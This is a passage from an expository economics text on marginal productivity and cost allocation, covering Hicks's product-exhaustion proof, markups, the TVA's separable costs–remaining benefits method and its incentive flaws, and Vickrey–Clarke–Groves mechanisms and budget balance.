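1. The profit of 48 attracts new owners, who bid for workers and machines.
2. The bidding raises wages and machine rents above 0.8. Firms respond by using fewer of each, since they hire only as long as the marginal product covers the price.
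3. As firms shrink, marginal products and output per worker rise. Two firms with 10 workers and 10 machines each make 100 in total, 20 more than the single large firm made with the same resources.
4. At this size each worker and each machine has a marginal product of 2.5. Paying for all twenty takes 50, exactly what the firm makes, and the attraction for new owners is gone.

Firms stop shrinking at the middle size, because it is the only one that breaks even. At a price of 2.5 for each worker and machine, a firm with 5 of each would pay 25 to make 20, and a firm with 20 of each would pay 100 to make 80. The owner of a firm that breaks even still earns something, because any management work and capital the owner supplies count as inputs. Zero profit means only that the owner gets no more than the same work and capital would earn in another firm.

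John Hicks gave the argument a compact mathematical form in an appendix to his book on wages in 1932. Flatau (2020), in *Hicks’s The Theory Of Wages*, credits him with showing, along Wicksell's lines, that the product is exhausted without constant returns at every scale. Let $w_i$ be the price of input $i$, $x_i$ its quantity, $f_i$ its marginal product and $Y$ output. The average cost of a unit of output is

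$$c=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{Y}.$$

At the lowest possible average cost, a slight change in any input leaves $c$ unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $x_i$ to zero gives $w_i=c f_i$. Multiply this by $x_i$ and add up over all the inputs:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i=c\sum_i x_i f_i.$$

The left side is total cost, which is also $cY$. Dividing by $c$ gives $Y=\sum_i x_i f_i$, so the marginal products add up to output. Free entry then brings the product's price down to $c$, so $w_i=cf_i$ means that each input earns the value of its marginal product.

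The proof needs constant returns only at the lowest point of the average cost curve. A smooth curve is flat there, so a small expansion leaves average cost unchanged. Wicksteed had assumed that the curve was flat everywhere.

### Where entry cannot close it

The argument fails if average cost is still falling when one company serves the whole market. Suppose a water network costs 1,000 dollars a day to run, plus 2 dollars for each household it serves, and the town has 500 households. One company can serve them all at an average cost of 4 dollars per household. If a second company builds its own network and takes half the households, each company's average cost is 6 dollars.

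Entry makes the problem worse here. Average cost is twice marginal cost even when one company serves the whole town, so the claims add up to twice the output. A company that charged only the marginal cost of 2 dollars would lose 1,000 dollars a day. Wicksell accepted that his equilibrium did not exist in such industries. He expected a monopoly, or a few firms that combined to share the market, and thought they could keep their profits because a rival large enough to compete would ruin both itself and them.

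Even when a best size exists, a market can be too small for its firms to reach it. With 15 workers and 15 machines, one firm makes about 69. Two firms that share them equally make 72 together, but each is below the best size, and its claims exceed its output by 28%. With 1,005 of each, a hundred equal firms would each have 10.05 workers and machines, and their claims would fall short of output by only about half a per cent. The argument therefore holds only if the best size is small compared with the market.

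Hicks noticed that hiring whole workers also creates slack. If the third labourer adds 6 to the crop and a fourth would add 4, the farmer will employ three at any wage between 4 and 6, so the marginal product sets a range for the wage instead of a single figure. According to Flatau, Hicks thought the range was usually narrow, because an employer can replace part of a worker's contribution with a different kind of worker or with equipment.

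### What market power does to the accounts

A firm that has to lower its price to sell more can maximise its profit without producing at the lowest average cost. Flatau observes that Hicks mostly passed over this further difficulty. Gerald Shove, who reviewed Hicks's book in 1933, and Joan Robinson, whose *Economics of Imperfect Competition* appeared the same year, worked out the consequence for wages. Such a firm compares the wage with the extra revenue a worker brings in. This revenue is less than the value of the extra product at its selling price, so the worker earns less than the value of his marginal product.

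As the comparison of average and marginal cost showed, a firm that minimises its costs and takes input prices as given pays each input marginal cost, $MC$, times its marginal product. Its payments to all inputs therefore come to $MC\times\varepsilon Y$, where $\varepsilon$ is returns to scale. Its revenue is $PY$, where $P$ is the price of the product. Writing $\mu=P/MC$ for the markup of price over marginal cost gives

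$$\frac{\text{payments to inputs}}{\text{revenue}}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}.$$

The remainder, $1-\varepsilon/\mu$, is pure profit, meaning profit after the owners have received a normal return on their capital.

A firm sells 100 units at 12 dollars each, with a marginal cost of 10 dollars and returns to scale of 1.05. Its markup is 1.2, so it pays its inputs 1.05/1.2, or 87.5%, of revenue. Suppose labour's claim is 60% of output and the other inputs' claims total 45%.

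| | Value of marginal products (dollars) | Payment (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 720 | 600 |
| Other inputs | 540 | 450 |
| Profit | | 150 |
| Total | 1,260 | 1,200 |

The claims exceed revenue by 60 dollars, but the firm still makes a profit of 150 dollars because it pays each input only five-sixths of its claim.

If new firms enter and take some of the firm's customers, its profit may disappear even though competition remains imperfect. Inputs receive all the revenue whenever the markup equals returns to scale. If both are 1.2, for example, each input still earns a sixth less than the value of its marginal product, so zero profit does not prove that a firm pays marginal products in full.

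Employers may have power over wages as well. Shove pointed out that if a firm must raise everyone's wage to hire one more worker, that worker costs the firm more than his own wage. If the extra cost in the example is a ninth of the wage, labour's payment falls from 600 to 540 dollars and profit rises to 210. The formula takes input prices as given, so it would overstate payments to inputs in such a firm.

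*Not-so-Cleansing Recessions* (2025) cites recent evidence that returns to scale are at most 1.05. With returns to scale that low, large markups would imply large profits.

| Markup | Payments to inputs, as a share of revenue | Pure profit, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 105% | −5% |
| 1.05 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.20 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 1.60 | 65.6% | 34.4% |

These figures assume returns to scale of exactly 1.05. If a firm's pure profit is 5% of revenue, its markup should be about 1.1. An estimated markup of 1.6 for the same firm would require returns to scale of about 1.5, far above the cited evidence, so at least one of the figures would have to be wrong. The comparison is valid only if all the figures count the same costs. Kariel and Savagar's estimates for UK firms, for example, leave out fixed costs, so a markup above them could cover overheads rather than provide profit.

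In a letter to Robinson that Flatau quotes, Hicks argued that over long periods a single seller usually faces very elastic demand, so competitive analysis is a fair approximation. The profit-maximising markup is $e/(e-1)$, where $e$ is the percentage fall in sales when the seller raises the price by 1%. Hicks's approximation is good at $e=21$, where the markup is 1.05, but at $e=6$ the markup is 1.2 and workers are paid a sixth less than the value of their marginal product.

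### Counting people instead of commodities

Hobson raised a different objection some years after Wicksteed's essay. He measured each factor's contribution by what production would lose without it, and found that the contributions added up to more than total output. HET Website illustrates this with numbers from the Austrian economist Friedrich von Wieser. Three units produce 10 together, and each would produce 3 in its next best use. If one is removed, the other two produce 6 in their next best uses, so the loss is 4. Paying each unit 4 would take 12, which is more than the 10 available. Clark, Edgeworth and Alfred Marshall replied that Hobson's units were too large, because the theory is about very small changes. That reply works for hours of labour or acres of land, but not for a person leaving a market, because he takes everything he owns with him.

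In *A Reformulation of the Marginal Productivity Theory of Distribution*, Ostroy (1984) uses the marginal products of persons instead of commodities, and characterises perfect competition as the case in which these add up. A person's marginal product is what everyone together would lose if he withdrew with all his resources. This applies the idea of a last unit's contribution to a whole economy.

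Counting commodities and counting people can give different totals even under constant returns. Suppose ten weavers and ten looms make 100 metres of cloth, and output is proportional to the square root of weavers times looms. Multiplying each commodity's marginal product by its quantity gives 50 metres for labour and 50 for looms, which add up to total output whoever owns the looms. The total for people, however, depends on who owns them. If one person has a monopoly over the looms, production stops when he withdraws, so his marginal product is 100 metres. Each weaver's is about 5.1, and the eleven people's contributions total about 151. If ten different people own one loom each, the total exceeds output by only 2.6%, as in the earlier count of separate weavers and looms.

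A short calculation shows why the sum is a test of competition. Write $m_i$ for person $i$'s last-unit contribution, and suppose that the contributions add up to $v(N)$ and everybody receives exactly his own. The others then have

$$v(N)-m_i=v(N\setminus\{i\}),$$

which is what they could make without person $i$. Nobody can therefore extract more from the others by threatening to leave, since they would lose nothing beyond what they already pay him.

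The same test can apply to the owner who puts a business together. In *Competitive Appropriation with Special Reference to Know-how* (Makowski and Ostroy, 2013), an employer's payment reflects the value of knowledge the employer owns. Wicksteed had no separate measure of speculating ability, but the loss from an employer's withdrawal could in principle provide one.

Marginal contributions can add up to more than total output even when there are many people. Suppose a town has ten builders and ten finishers, and one of each can together make a table worth 20, but nobody can make one alone. The town makes 200, but losing any one person would reduce output by 20, so the contributions add up to 400. If an eleventh finisher arrives, each finisher contributes nothing because the town can replace any one of them. Each builder still contributes 20, so the total is exactly 200. The spare finisher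 would work for almost nothing, so the other finishers cannot hold out for more. With a thousand builders and a thousand finishers, the contributions would again add up to twice the town's output, because losing one person would still leave someone without a partner.

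## Scaling marginal products to fit the total, and the incentives this distorts

Where competition leaves a gap between claims and output, the simplest remedy is to multiply every claim by the same number so that the payments fit. Write $m_i$ for unit $i$'s last-unit contribution, and $M$ for the sum of these contributions over all the units. The scaled marginal rule pays

$$\varphi_i=\frac{v(N)}{M}\,m_i.$$

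For inputs that vary by degree, the claim $x_i f_i$ replaces $m_i$. *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games* (Gilles and van den Brink, 2025) lists the rule under its current technical name, the proportional allocation of non-separable contributions.

The shares always sum to total output. But the fraction $v(N)/M$, which we can call the payout rate, usually changes when any one unit's contributions change, and every other unit's share changes with it.

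### When one worker improves

Suppose Ann gets faster, so that she makes 20 alone instead of 10 and the pair makes 30 instead of 20.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 10 | 20 |
| Ben alone | 0 | 0 |
| Together | 20 | 30 |
| Ann's last-unit contribution | 20 | 30 |
| Ben's last-unit contribution | 10 | 10 |
| Payout rate | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Ann's share | 13.33 | 22.50 |
| Ben's share | 6.67 | 7.50 |

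Ben still adds nothing to an empty workshop and 10 when he joins Ann, so under the marginality principle his share should stay the same, but it rises by 0.83. Ann's share rises by 9.17, or about 0.92 for each unit she added. If the extra speed required a machine that cost her 9.50 a day, she would not rent it, even though it would raise the workshop's output by 10.

At the car dealership, where the claims add up to less than the total, one worker's improvement has the opposite effect on the other. The two sellers together sell 6 cars and have claims of 4 and 1, so the payout rate is 1.2 and they receive 4.80 and 1.20. If the stronger seller learns to sell one more car on either shift, total sales rise to 7 and the claims to 5 and 1, so the shares become 5.83 and 1.17. The stronger seller gains slightly more than the car she added. The weaker seller loses 0.03 without having done anything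 differently, and so has a small incentive to prefer that the colleague not improve.

The direction follows from the formula. If one unit adds $t$ to the output of every coalition it joins, both total output and the sum of the claims rise by $t$, so the payout rate becomes

$$\frac{v(N)+t}{M+t}.$$

Adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction moves it towards one. Everyone else therefore gains if the payout rate was below one, and loses if it was above one.

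### Dams on the Tennessee

Engineers have used a version of this rule for decades. The Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933 required the TVA to allocate the costs of its dams among the purposes they served. In 1938 the TVA said it had relied on judgment rather than any one formula. J. S. Ransmeier, who published a study of the TVA's methods in 1942, compared pure judgment to the "trance method" of valuing utility. According to Ransmeier, as retold by Young, the TVA did use a formula and then rounded the results. The formula was a variant of a proposal by Martin Glaeser, an economics professor at the University of Wisconsin. After further refinements, it became the separable costs–remaining benefits method, which has three steps.

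1. Charge each purpose its separable cost, the amount by which including it raises the cost of the whole project.
2. Subtract the separable cost from what a separate project for that purpose would cost. The difference is the purpose's remaining benefit. If the purpose is worth less than a separate project would cost, planners start from its worth instead.
3. Add up the separable costs, subtract them from the total, and divide what is left in proportion to the remaining benefits.

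Young applies the method to a modified version of the TVA's figures. He keeps the cost of every smaller project but raises the cost of the full project from 412,584 to 515,000 thousand dollars. A dam for navigation and flood control would cost 301,607, one for navigation and power 378,821, and one for flood control and power 367,370. Navigation's separable cost, for example, is 515,000 − 367,370 = 147,630.

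| Thousands of dollars | Navigation | Flood control | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate project | 163,520 | 140,826 | 250,096 | 554,442 |
| Separable cost | 147,630 | 136,179 | 213,393 | 497,202 |
| Remaining benefit | 15,890 | 4,647 | 36,703 | 57,240 |
| Share of remaining cost | 4,941 | 1,445 | 11,412 | 17,798 |
| Bill | 152,571 | 137,624 | 224,805 | 515,000 |
| Saving on a separate project | 10,949 | 3,202 | 25,291 | 39,442 |

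Nothing in the three steps mentions scaling, but the last row is the scaled marginal rule. A purpose's remaining benefit is its last-unit contribution to savings, $m_i$. These contributions sum to $M=57{,}240$, while the project saves only $V=39{,}442$. The difference, 17,798, is exactly the cost that the third step divides. Each purpose therefore saves its remaining benefit minus its share of that difference:

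$$m_i-\frac{m_i}{M}(M-V)=\frac{V}{M}\,m_i.$$

The payout rate is 39,442/57,240, or about 69%.

Dividing savings instead of output removes the distortion in the furniture workshop. Ann and Ben gain 10 by working together, and each has a claim to all 10, so each receives 5. Ann's total is 15 and Ben's is 5. When Ann's solo output rises by 10, her total rises to 25 and Ben's stays at 5, so she keeps everything she added. With three or more units, the contributions to savings can change in more complicated ways, and the distortion returns.

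### An overrun that lowers a bill

Suppose the full project costs $3 million more, while the costs of all the smaller projects stay the same. Each purpose's separable cost rises by $3 million, so its contribution to savings falls by the same amount.

| Thousands of dollars | Navigation | Flood control | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to savings before | 15,890 | 4,647 | 36,703 | 57,240 |
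| Contribution to savings after | 12,890 | 1,647 | 33,703 | 48,240 |
| Bill before | 152,571 | 137,624 | 224,805 | 515,000 |
| Bill after | 153,782 | 139,582 | 224,636 | 518,000 |
| Change in bill | +1,211 | +1,958 | −169 | +3,000 |

Power's bill falls by about 169, although the project now costs more and power contributes less to its savings than before. Under the Shapley value, each purpose would pay 1,000 of the overrun.

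The reversal happens because the same loss of 3,000 reduces power's claim by 8% but flood control's by 65%. Power's share of total claims therefore rises from 64% to 70%. The savings to be divided fall by less than 8%, from 39,442 to 36,442, so power receives more than before.

A short derivation shows when this can happen. Let $h$ be the overrun, $n$ the number of units and $x_i=m_iV/M$ unit $i$'s saving before the overrun. Afterwards, every contribution and the total saving are smaller by $h$, and the sum of the contributions is smaller by $nh$. As long as all the contributions remain positive, unit $i$ gains if

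$$\frac{(m_i-h)(V-h)}{M-nh}>\frac{m_iV}{M}.$$

Multiplying out and dividing by $h$ reduces this to

$$n\,x_i>m_i+V-h.$$

For power, the left side is 3 × 25,291, or about 75,872, and the right side is 36,703 + 39,442 − 3,000 = 73,145. The condition holds for any overrun above about 273 thousand dollars. A smaller overrun raises power's bill slightly.

On the TVA's original estimate of 412,584, power's bill would fall below its starting level only if the overrun exceeded about 118,500. Flood control's whole contribution to savings on that estimate is 107,063, so a smaller overrun would already have reduced it to zero. Young's example thus depends on a project that saves 7% of the cost of separate projects, whereas the original estimate implied a saving of 26%.

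Reversals can also occur where the savings are large. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, studied 18 municipalities in southern Sweden, combined into six groups. Separate water systems would have cost 108.61 million Swedish crowns and a joint system 83.82 million, a saving of 23%. When they added an overrun of 4 million crowns, the separable costs–remaining benefits method lowered the bill of one group, the towns of Kävlinge and Lomma, from 5.62 to 5.46 million. The group around Ängelholm contributed least to the savings. The overrun cut its contribution from 4.59 to 0.59 million and raised its bill by 1.88 million, almost half the overrun.

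Neither reversal involves much money. Power's rebate is less than 0.1% of its bill, and the Swedish towns' rebate is about 3% of theirs. But a participant that pays none of an overrun has no financial reason to help prevent it.

### What a manager can gain

Companies face the same problem when several divisions share a computer centre or a head office. In a 1981 study cited in the collection Young edited, 80% of the firms surveyed charged their divisions for some of the cost of central management and services. Division managers have some control over the figures that determine these charges, because they influence the costs of every group of divisions that includes their own.

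Suppose the three purposes in the TVA example are divisions, and the manager of the power division supervises construction of the shared facility. If this manager lets 3,000 of waste through, the division's bill falls by 169. By the same table, if the facility costs 518,000 and an engineer from another division finds a way to save 3,000, the power division's bill rises by 169, so its manager has a reason to find fault with the plan. Young concluded that such methods "reward inefficiency and sloth".

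The power division's manager gains only from waste that appears when all three divisions share the facility. If the division became wasteful in everything it did, it would add 3,000 to the cost of its separate project and to that of each joint project it could join. The savings from cooperation would not change, so the division would pay the full 3,000 itself. Waste that appears only in the three-division project may be the hardest kind to detect, since no smaller project exists to compare it with.

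A participant can also gain by blocking an improvement that doesn't change its own contributions. The sponsors of the lecture tour in New York, Boston and Chicago have claims of 90, 120 and 60 dollars on savings of 180. The scaled rule gives them 60, 80 and 40 dollars, which leaves bills of 60, 100 and 380. If an airline then offers 30 dollars off any trip that includes both Boston and Chicago, the fare for those two cities falls from 510 to 480 dollars and the fare for all three falls from 540 to 510. New York still adds 30 dollars to the cost of the other two, and its contributions to every other group are also unchanged.

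| Dollars | New York | Boston | Chicago | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim on savings before | 90 | 120 | 60 | 270 |
| Claim on savings after | 90 | 150 | 90 | 330 |
| Bill before | 60.00 | 100.00 | 380.00 | 540 |
| Bill after | 62.73 | 84.55 | 362.73 | 510 |

The tour now costs 30 dollars less, but New York pays 2.73 dollars more. If New York's sponsor books the tickets, it has a reason to choose another airline.

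The discount raises two claims by 30 dollars each but the savings by only 30 dollars. More generally, suppose an improvement adds $t$ to the savings whenever all $k$ units in a particular set take part. The payout rate changes from $V/M$ to $(V+t)/(M+kt)$. If $V/M$ was above $1/k$, the rate falls and the units outside the set lose. On the lecture tour the payout rate was two-thirds and $k$ was 2, so New York lost. Had the rate been below one half, New York would have gained and could have left the bargaining to the other two sponsors.

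A manager may gain from a change in technology that leaves total output the same. Suppose two teams work independently for one shift each. The first team makes 1 tonne per shift, however many shifts it works. The second can use either of two processes. Its output in tonnes is the square of its number of shifts under one process and the square root under the other. Both processes make 1 tonne in one shift, so total output is 2 tonnes either way.

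| Second team's process | First team's claim | Second team's claim | First team's share | Second team's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Square root | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The first team's share doubles if the second team uses the square-root process, although this doesn't change the first team's own productivity at any level. The first team's manager would gain by arguing for that process, even though it would make only 1.41 tonnes in two shifts and the alternative would make 4.

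Young (1985) warned in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation* that any method of dividing the costs of common facilities can give product managers reasons to alter the production function to their own advantage. He proposed that a product whose marginal cost falls at every level of production should be charged a lower unit cost. For whole units, the corresponding requirement is strong monotonicity. The allocation after the overrun violates this requirement because power is charged less, even though it adds 3,000 more than before to the cost of serving the other two purposes and at least as much as before to the cost of serving any other group.

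Young's argument is about what a manager could gain, not how far managers act on such incentives. The examples assume that the manager knows the costs of all the relevant groups. A manager with only a rough idea of these costs might not notice a gain of 169 on a bill of 224,805. The incentive is more dangerous where the people who supply the cost estimates also pay the bills.

### Reasons to use the rule anyway

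For $n$ units, the method uses only $2n+1$ figures: the cost of serving each unit alone, the cost of serving all the others without it, and the total cost. The Shapley value requires the cost of every coalition, which for the 18 Swedish municipalities would have meant 262,143 estimates instead of 37. The researchers therefore combined the municipalities into six groups.

*Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (Eriksen and Kazempour, 2026) gives a recent example from electricity supply. A Danish company buys power for 19 consumers and pays a penalty when their combined use differs from its forecast in a direction that strains the grid. Pooling the consumers reduced the penalties by 10% in 2024 because their forecast errors partly cancel out. The scaled rule needed 39 cost figures to divide this saving, while the Shapley value needed 524,288. The scaled rule's charges were also stable, meaning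 that no group of consumers would have paid less by leaving.

Eriksen and Kazempour point out that the rule does not guarantee this stability in general. It ignores all groups of intermediate size. In Sweden, for example, three neighbouring groups of municipalities could have supplied themselves for 27.26 million crowns, but the separable costs–remaining benefits method would have charged them 29.80 million to take part in the joint system. Needing less data is still valuable when every estimate requires an engineering study, but it does not reduce the incentive to let costs rise.

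Familiarity is another practical advantage. Young describes the method as the main one in civil engineering textbooks for allocating the costs of multipurpose reservoirs, and the same collection documents its use for the Sameura Dam in Japan, built between 1963 and 1970. He also considers precedent a legitimate reason to choose a method. Participants who have accepted a formula before may spend less time disputing it. But their acceptance is weaker evidence that the formula is fair if nobody has told them that a cost overrun can lower someone's bill.

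The economist Dermot Gately arrived at the same division in 1974 from a theory of bargaining. He was studying how regions of India should share the gains from a joint investment in electric power, and he asked how much damage each region could do by leaving. Staudacher and Anwander (2019), in *Conditions for the uniqueness of the Gately point for cooperative games*, give the general definition of a unit's "propensity to disrupt". It is the loss that the unit's departure would cause the others, divided by the loss it would cause the unit itself. When the units are dividing savings, this is

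$$d_i=\frac{m_i-x_i}{x_i}=\frac{m_i}{x_i}-1.$$

Gately proposed minimizing the largest of these ratios, which requires them all to be equal. Then $m_i/x_i$ is the same for every unit, so each unit's savings are proportional to its last-unit contribution.

In the modified TVA example, every purpose has a propensity to disrupt of 0.45. If power left, the other two purposes would together lose 11,412, which is 0.45 times the saving of 25,291 that power would lose. Dividing the savings equally would give each purpose 13,147. Power's ratio would then be 1.79, giving it a strong threat to leave. Flood control's would be −0.65, so the others would be better off without it.

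Gately's argument thus gives a reason to prefer proportional shares to equal ones when participants can leave one at a time. But it takes the costs as given. After the overrun of 3,000, all three ratios are equal again, at 0.32, so both sets of bills satisfy Gately's criterion, and it has no bearing on the change from one to the other.

The criterion can also fail to produce an answer. Staudacher and Anwander describe three agents whose separate projects would cost 7, 8 and 9. Cooperating saves 1 in total, whether two of them take part or all three. If any one agent left, the saving would be the same, so every last-unit contribution is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The ratio is −1 however the agents divide the saving. They could leave one agent out and still save as much, but the rule cannot determine which one.

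A more recent defence concerns effort. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović (2012), in *Designing Incentives in Online Collaborative Environments*, modelled people who divide their time among several projects, such as questions on a website where answers earn attention. A fixed rule divides each project's value among its contributors, and each person tries to maximise their own reward. The model assumes that an extra participant never reduces the total value. If everyone receives at least their marginal contribution to each project, then the total value is at least half of the maximum possible in any outcome where no group can make all its members better off by jointly changing how they divide their time.

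The scaled marginal rule meets this condition when contributions shrink as a group grows, because the payout rate is then at least one. The guarantee then also covers outcomes that are stable only against changes by one person at a time. When people's efforts depend on each other, the payout rate falls below one and the guarantee weakens. If each person receives only two-thirds of their marginal contribution, as Ann and Ben did at first, the guaranteed minimum falls from 50% to 40% of the maximum. If everyone is essential to a project, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of participants.

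This is good evidence that scaled rewards need not destroy the motivation to work, at least where contributors can partly replace each other. But one half is only a lower bound, and the people in the model only choose how to divide their time, with the technology fixed. They cannot inflate a joint cost, reject a colleague's better method or steer a team towards a different process, so the result does not answer Young's objection about managers.

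Young and colleagues concluded in 1982 that no single method of allocating costs is best, but that on grounds of fairness the separable costs–remaining benefits method "may be one of the worst". They considered it a basic requirement that nobody's bill should fall when total costs rise. The method fails this requirement, they argued, because it mixes marginal costs into the simple idea of charging people in proportion to their benefits. They also found that the bills can depend on whether planners include costs that a participant would face in any case, such as the cost of a local pumping station. This happens when the participant's benefit, rather than the cost of a separate project, limits what it would pay.

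Among the traditional methods, the researchers thought that dividing costs in proportion to a single measure might be better, provided that the participants considered it fair and did not dispute the figures. The Swedish municipalities used population. Under that rule an overrun raises everybody's bill, but the bills no longer reflect how much each participant contributes to the savings. The group around Malmö could have supplied itself for 20.81 million crowns. It would have paid 16.66 million under the method that the researchers criticised, and 34.22 million in proportion to population.

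## Paying full marginal products and covering the difference from outside

Scaling is necessary only because the shares have to sum to total output. If an outsider covers any shortfall and keeps any surplus, every unit can receive its last-unit contribution in full. In the furniture workshop, Ann and Ben make 20 together, so the outsider adds 10 to pay Ann 20 and Ben 10. At the car dealership, the sellers get the value of 4 cars and 1 car, and the outsider keeps the value of the sixth car. Nobody needs an outsider when the contributions already add up to total output, as in Ostroy's account of perfect competition.

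Each unit then gains everything it adds. Ann keeps the whole 10 that her faster work brings in, instead of the 9.17 she would keep under the scaled rule, and Ben's pay stays at 10. On the modified TVA project, the outsider would have to cover a shortfall of 17,798 thousand dollars. A cost overrun would raise every purpose's bill by its full amount, so no manager could profit from it.

The outsider can try to recover the money through fixed charges. Charging Ann and Ben 5 each would balance the workshop's books this year. But if Ben gets better only at finishing Ann's furniture, so that the pair makes 30, their marginal contributions become 30 and 20. After the same charges they receive 25 and 15, a total of 40, which is 10 more than they make.

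### Getting truthful reports

So far, whoever divides the output has known what every group could produce. Often only the units know this, and they may misreport it if their shares depend on their reports. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) studied a company whose head office makes a decision that affects all its divisions but has to ask the division managers for the facts. He proposed paying each manager the division's own profit plus the profit that head office expects the other divisions to make, minus a fixed charge. Apart from the charge, each manager receives the profit of the whole company, so no manager has a reason to mislead head office about how to increase it.

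Economists call this family of schemes Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms because William Vickrey and Edward Clarke developed versions of the idea before Groves. Suppose a company is considering a computer centre that would cost 90 a day and serve three divisions. The centre would be worth 55 a day to Sales, 25 to Design and 20 to Research, so building it would create a net benefit of 10 a day.

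1. Each manager reports what the centre is worth to the division.
2. Head office builds the centre if the reports total at least 90.
3. For each division, head office works out the largest net benefit that the other two could have without it. No two divisions value the centre at 90 between them, so this figure is zero in every case.
4. Head office subtracts the net benefit that the other two get from the actual decision, counting the centre's whole cost against them. The result is the division's charge. For Sales, the other two value the centre at 45, so their net benefit is 45 − 90 = −45, and Sales pays 0 − (−45) = 45.

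| Division | Value of the centre | Value to the other two | Charge | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 55 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Design | 25 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Research | 20 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 70 | 30 |

Every division gains 10, which is also its marginal contribution to total welfare, since the company gains 10 with the division and nothing without it. To see that this holds generally, write $b_i$ for division $i$'s value, $C$ for the cost of the centre and $W(S)$ for the largest net benefit available to the divisions in $S$. If the company builds the centre, division $i$'s value minus its charge is

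$$b_i-\Bigl[W(N\setminus\{i\})-\Bigl(\sum_{j\neq i}b_j-C\Bigr)\Bigr]=W(N)-W(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

The manager of division $i$ cannot influence the last term, which depends only on the other divisions. The manager can therefore gain more only by increasing the total net benefit, and an honest report lets head office increase it.

The Sales manager's report can affect whether the company builds the centre, but not what Sales pays for it. If the manager reported 40 instead of 55, the reports would total 85, head office would reject the centre, and Sales would lose its gain of 10. If the true value were 40 and the manager reported 55, Sales would pay 45 for something worth 40. If the cost were instead divided in proportion to reported values, Sales would pay 49.50 with an honest report and about 45.50 with a report of 46. If every manager understated the value like this, the company would reject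 a worthwhile project.

### Why the budget does not balance

The charges total 70 and the centre costs 90, so head office has to pay the other 20. This is the usual gap between claims and output, because three divisions each receive the whole net benefit of 10 and so claim 30 in total.

A different starting point turns the deficit into a surplus. Suppose each division owes a third of the cost, or 30, if the company builds the centre, and pays extra only if its report changes the decision. Without Sales, the company would reject the centre, because Design and Research would together pay 60 for something worth 45 to them. Sales's report reverses that decision, so Sales pays the 15 they lose on top of its own 30. The company then collects 45 + 30 + 30 = 105, which is 15 more than the cost. Honest reporting is still best for every manager, but Design and Research end up worse off than without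 the centre.

Returning the surplus in equal parts would give each division 5 but also give the Design manager a reason to lie. If the manager reported 20 instead of 25, the centre would still go ahead. The apparent loss to Design and Research would rise to 20, Sales would pay that much extra, and Design's rebate would rise from 5 to 6.67.

A surplus can also arise when units bid for a service. Young (1980), in *Cost Allocation and Demand Revelation in Public Enterprises*, described three towns that bid to join a water system. A regulator serves whichever group's bids exceed its cost by the most. The bidding settles where the towns offer 26, 30 and 36, which is what each adds to the cost of serving the other two. These bids total 92 and the joint system costs 86, so 6 is left over. Young suggested that one could see such a surplus as the price of obtaining information or, in some cases, as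 a consequence of the cost structure.

A company with two divisions shows that no choice of fixed charges can balance a VCG mechanism's budget in every case. The centre again costs 90, and each division values it at either 40 or 60. The net benefit is 30 if both values are 60, 10 if only one is, and zero if both are 40, because the company then doesn't build. Each division receives the total net benefit minus a charge that depends only on the other's report. The budget balances only if the two charges sum to the net benefit in every case.

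- Add the case where both values are 60 to the case where both are 40. The charges must total 30 + 0 = 30.
- Add the two cases where the values differ. The charges must total 10 + 10 = 20.

Both sums contain the same four charges, one for each possible report by each division. They can't equal 30 and 20 at once.

This argument rules out only VCG mechanisms, but Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that there is no alternative. Any method that makes honesty best and leads to efficient decisions is equivalent to a member of Groves's family. In the collection edited by Young, Groves combined these results into a theorem about companies, which he credited to Green and Laffont, Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker. No cost-sharing method can meet all three of these requirements:

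- The charges sum to exactly the full cost, whatever the managers report.
- Each manager does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other managers report.
- Honest reports lead to the decision with the largest total net benefit.

The impossibility remains even if managers may send any kind of message and each charge may depend on all the messages. It does depend on managers caring about their division's benefit minus its charge, both measured in money, and on head office not knowing the benefits in advance. *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids* (2016) adds that the set of possible valuations must be sufficiently rich. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) identifies some auctions of several objects where all three requirements are compatible.

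Groves concluded that full cost allocation is the wrong tool if a company mainly wants good decisions and its managers follow the incentives it sets. Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, proved that if a method without randomness is truthful and always balances the budget, it must ignore one participant's valuation and pass the others' money to that participant. If that participant is Research in the three-division company, the decision depends only on Sales, which gains 25 after its cost share, and Design, which loses 5. The centre goes ahead, and Sales pays an extra 5 to Research. Sales is then billed 35, Design 30 and Research 25, which sum to 90. But the company would still build the centre if it were worth nothing to Research, and would then spend 90 on something worth 80. Nath and Sandholm show that this kind of loss shrinks as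 the group grows.

Another option is to weaken the honesty requirement. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* cites a scheme by Kenneth Arrow, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that is efficient and always balances the budget. Under this scheme, honesty is best on average if the others are honest too, but not against every possible set of reports from the others. Some participants may also prefer to stay out.

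### Getting close to balance

Much recent work aims to keep the leftover money small while preserving honesty and efficient decisions. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) uses an example with bids of 9, 6 and 1. The winner pays 6 and gains 3, which is her marginal contribution because the object would be worth only 6 to the next bidder. If the bidders are housemates with no outside seller, they have to decide what to do with the 6.

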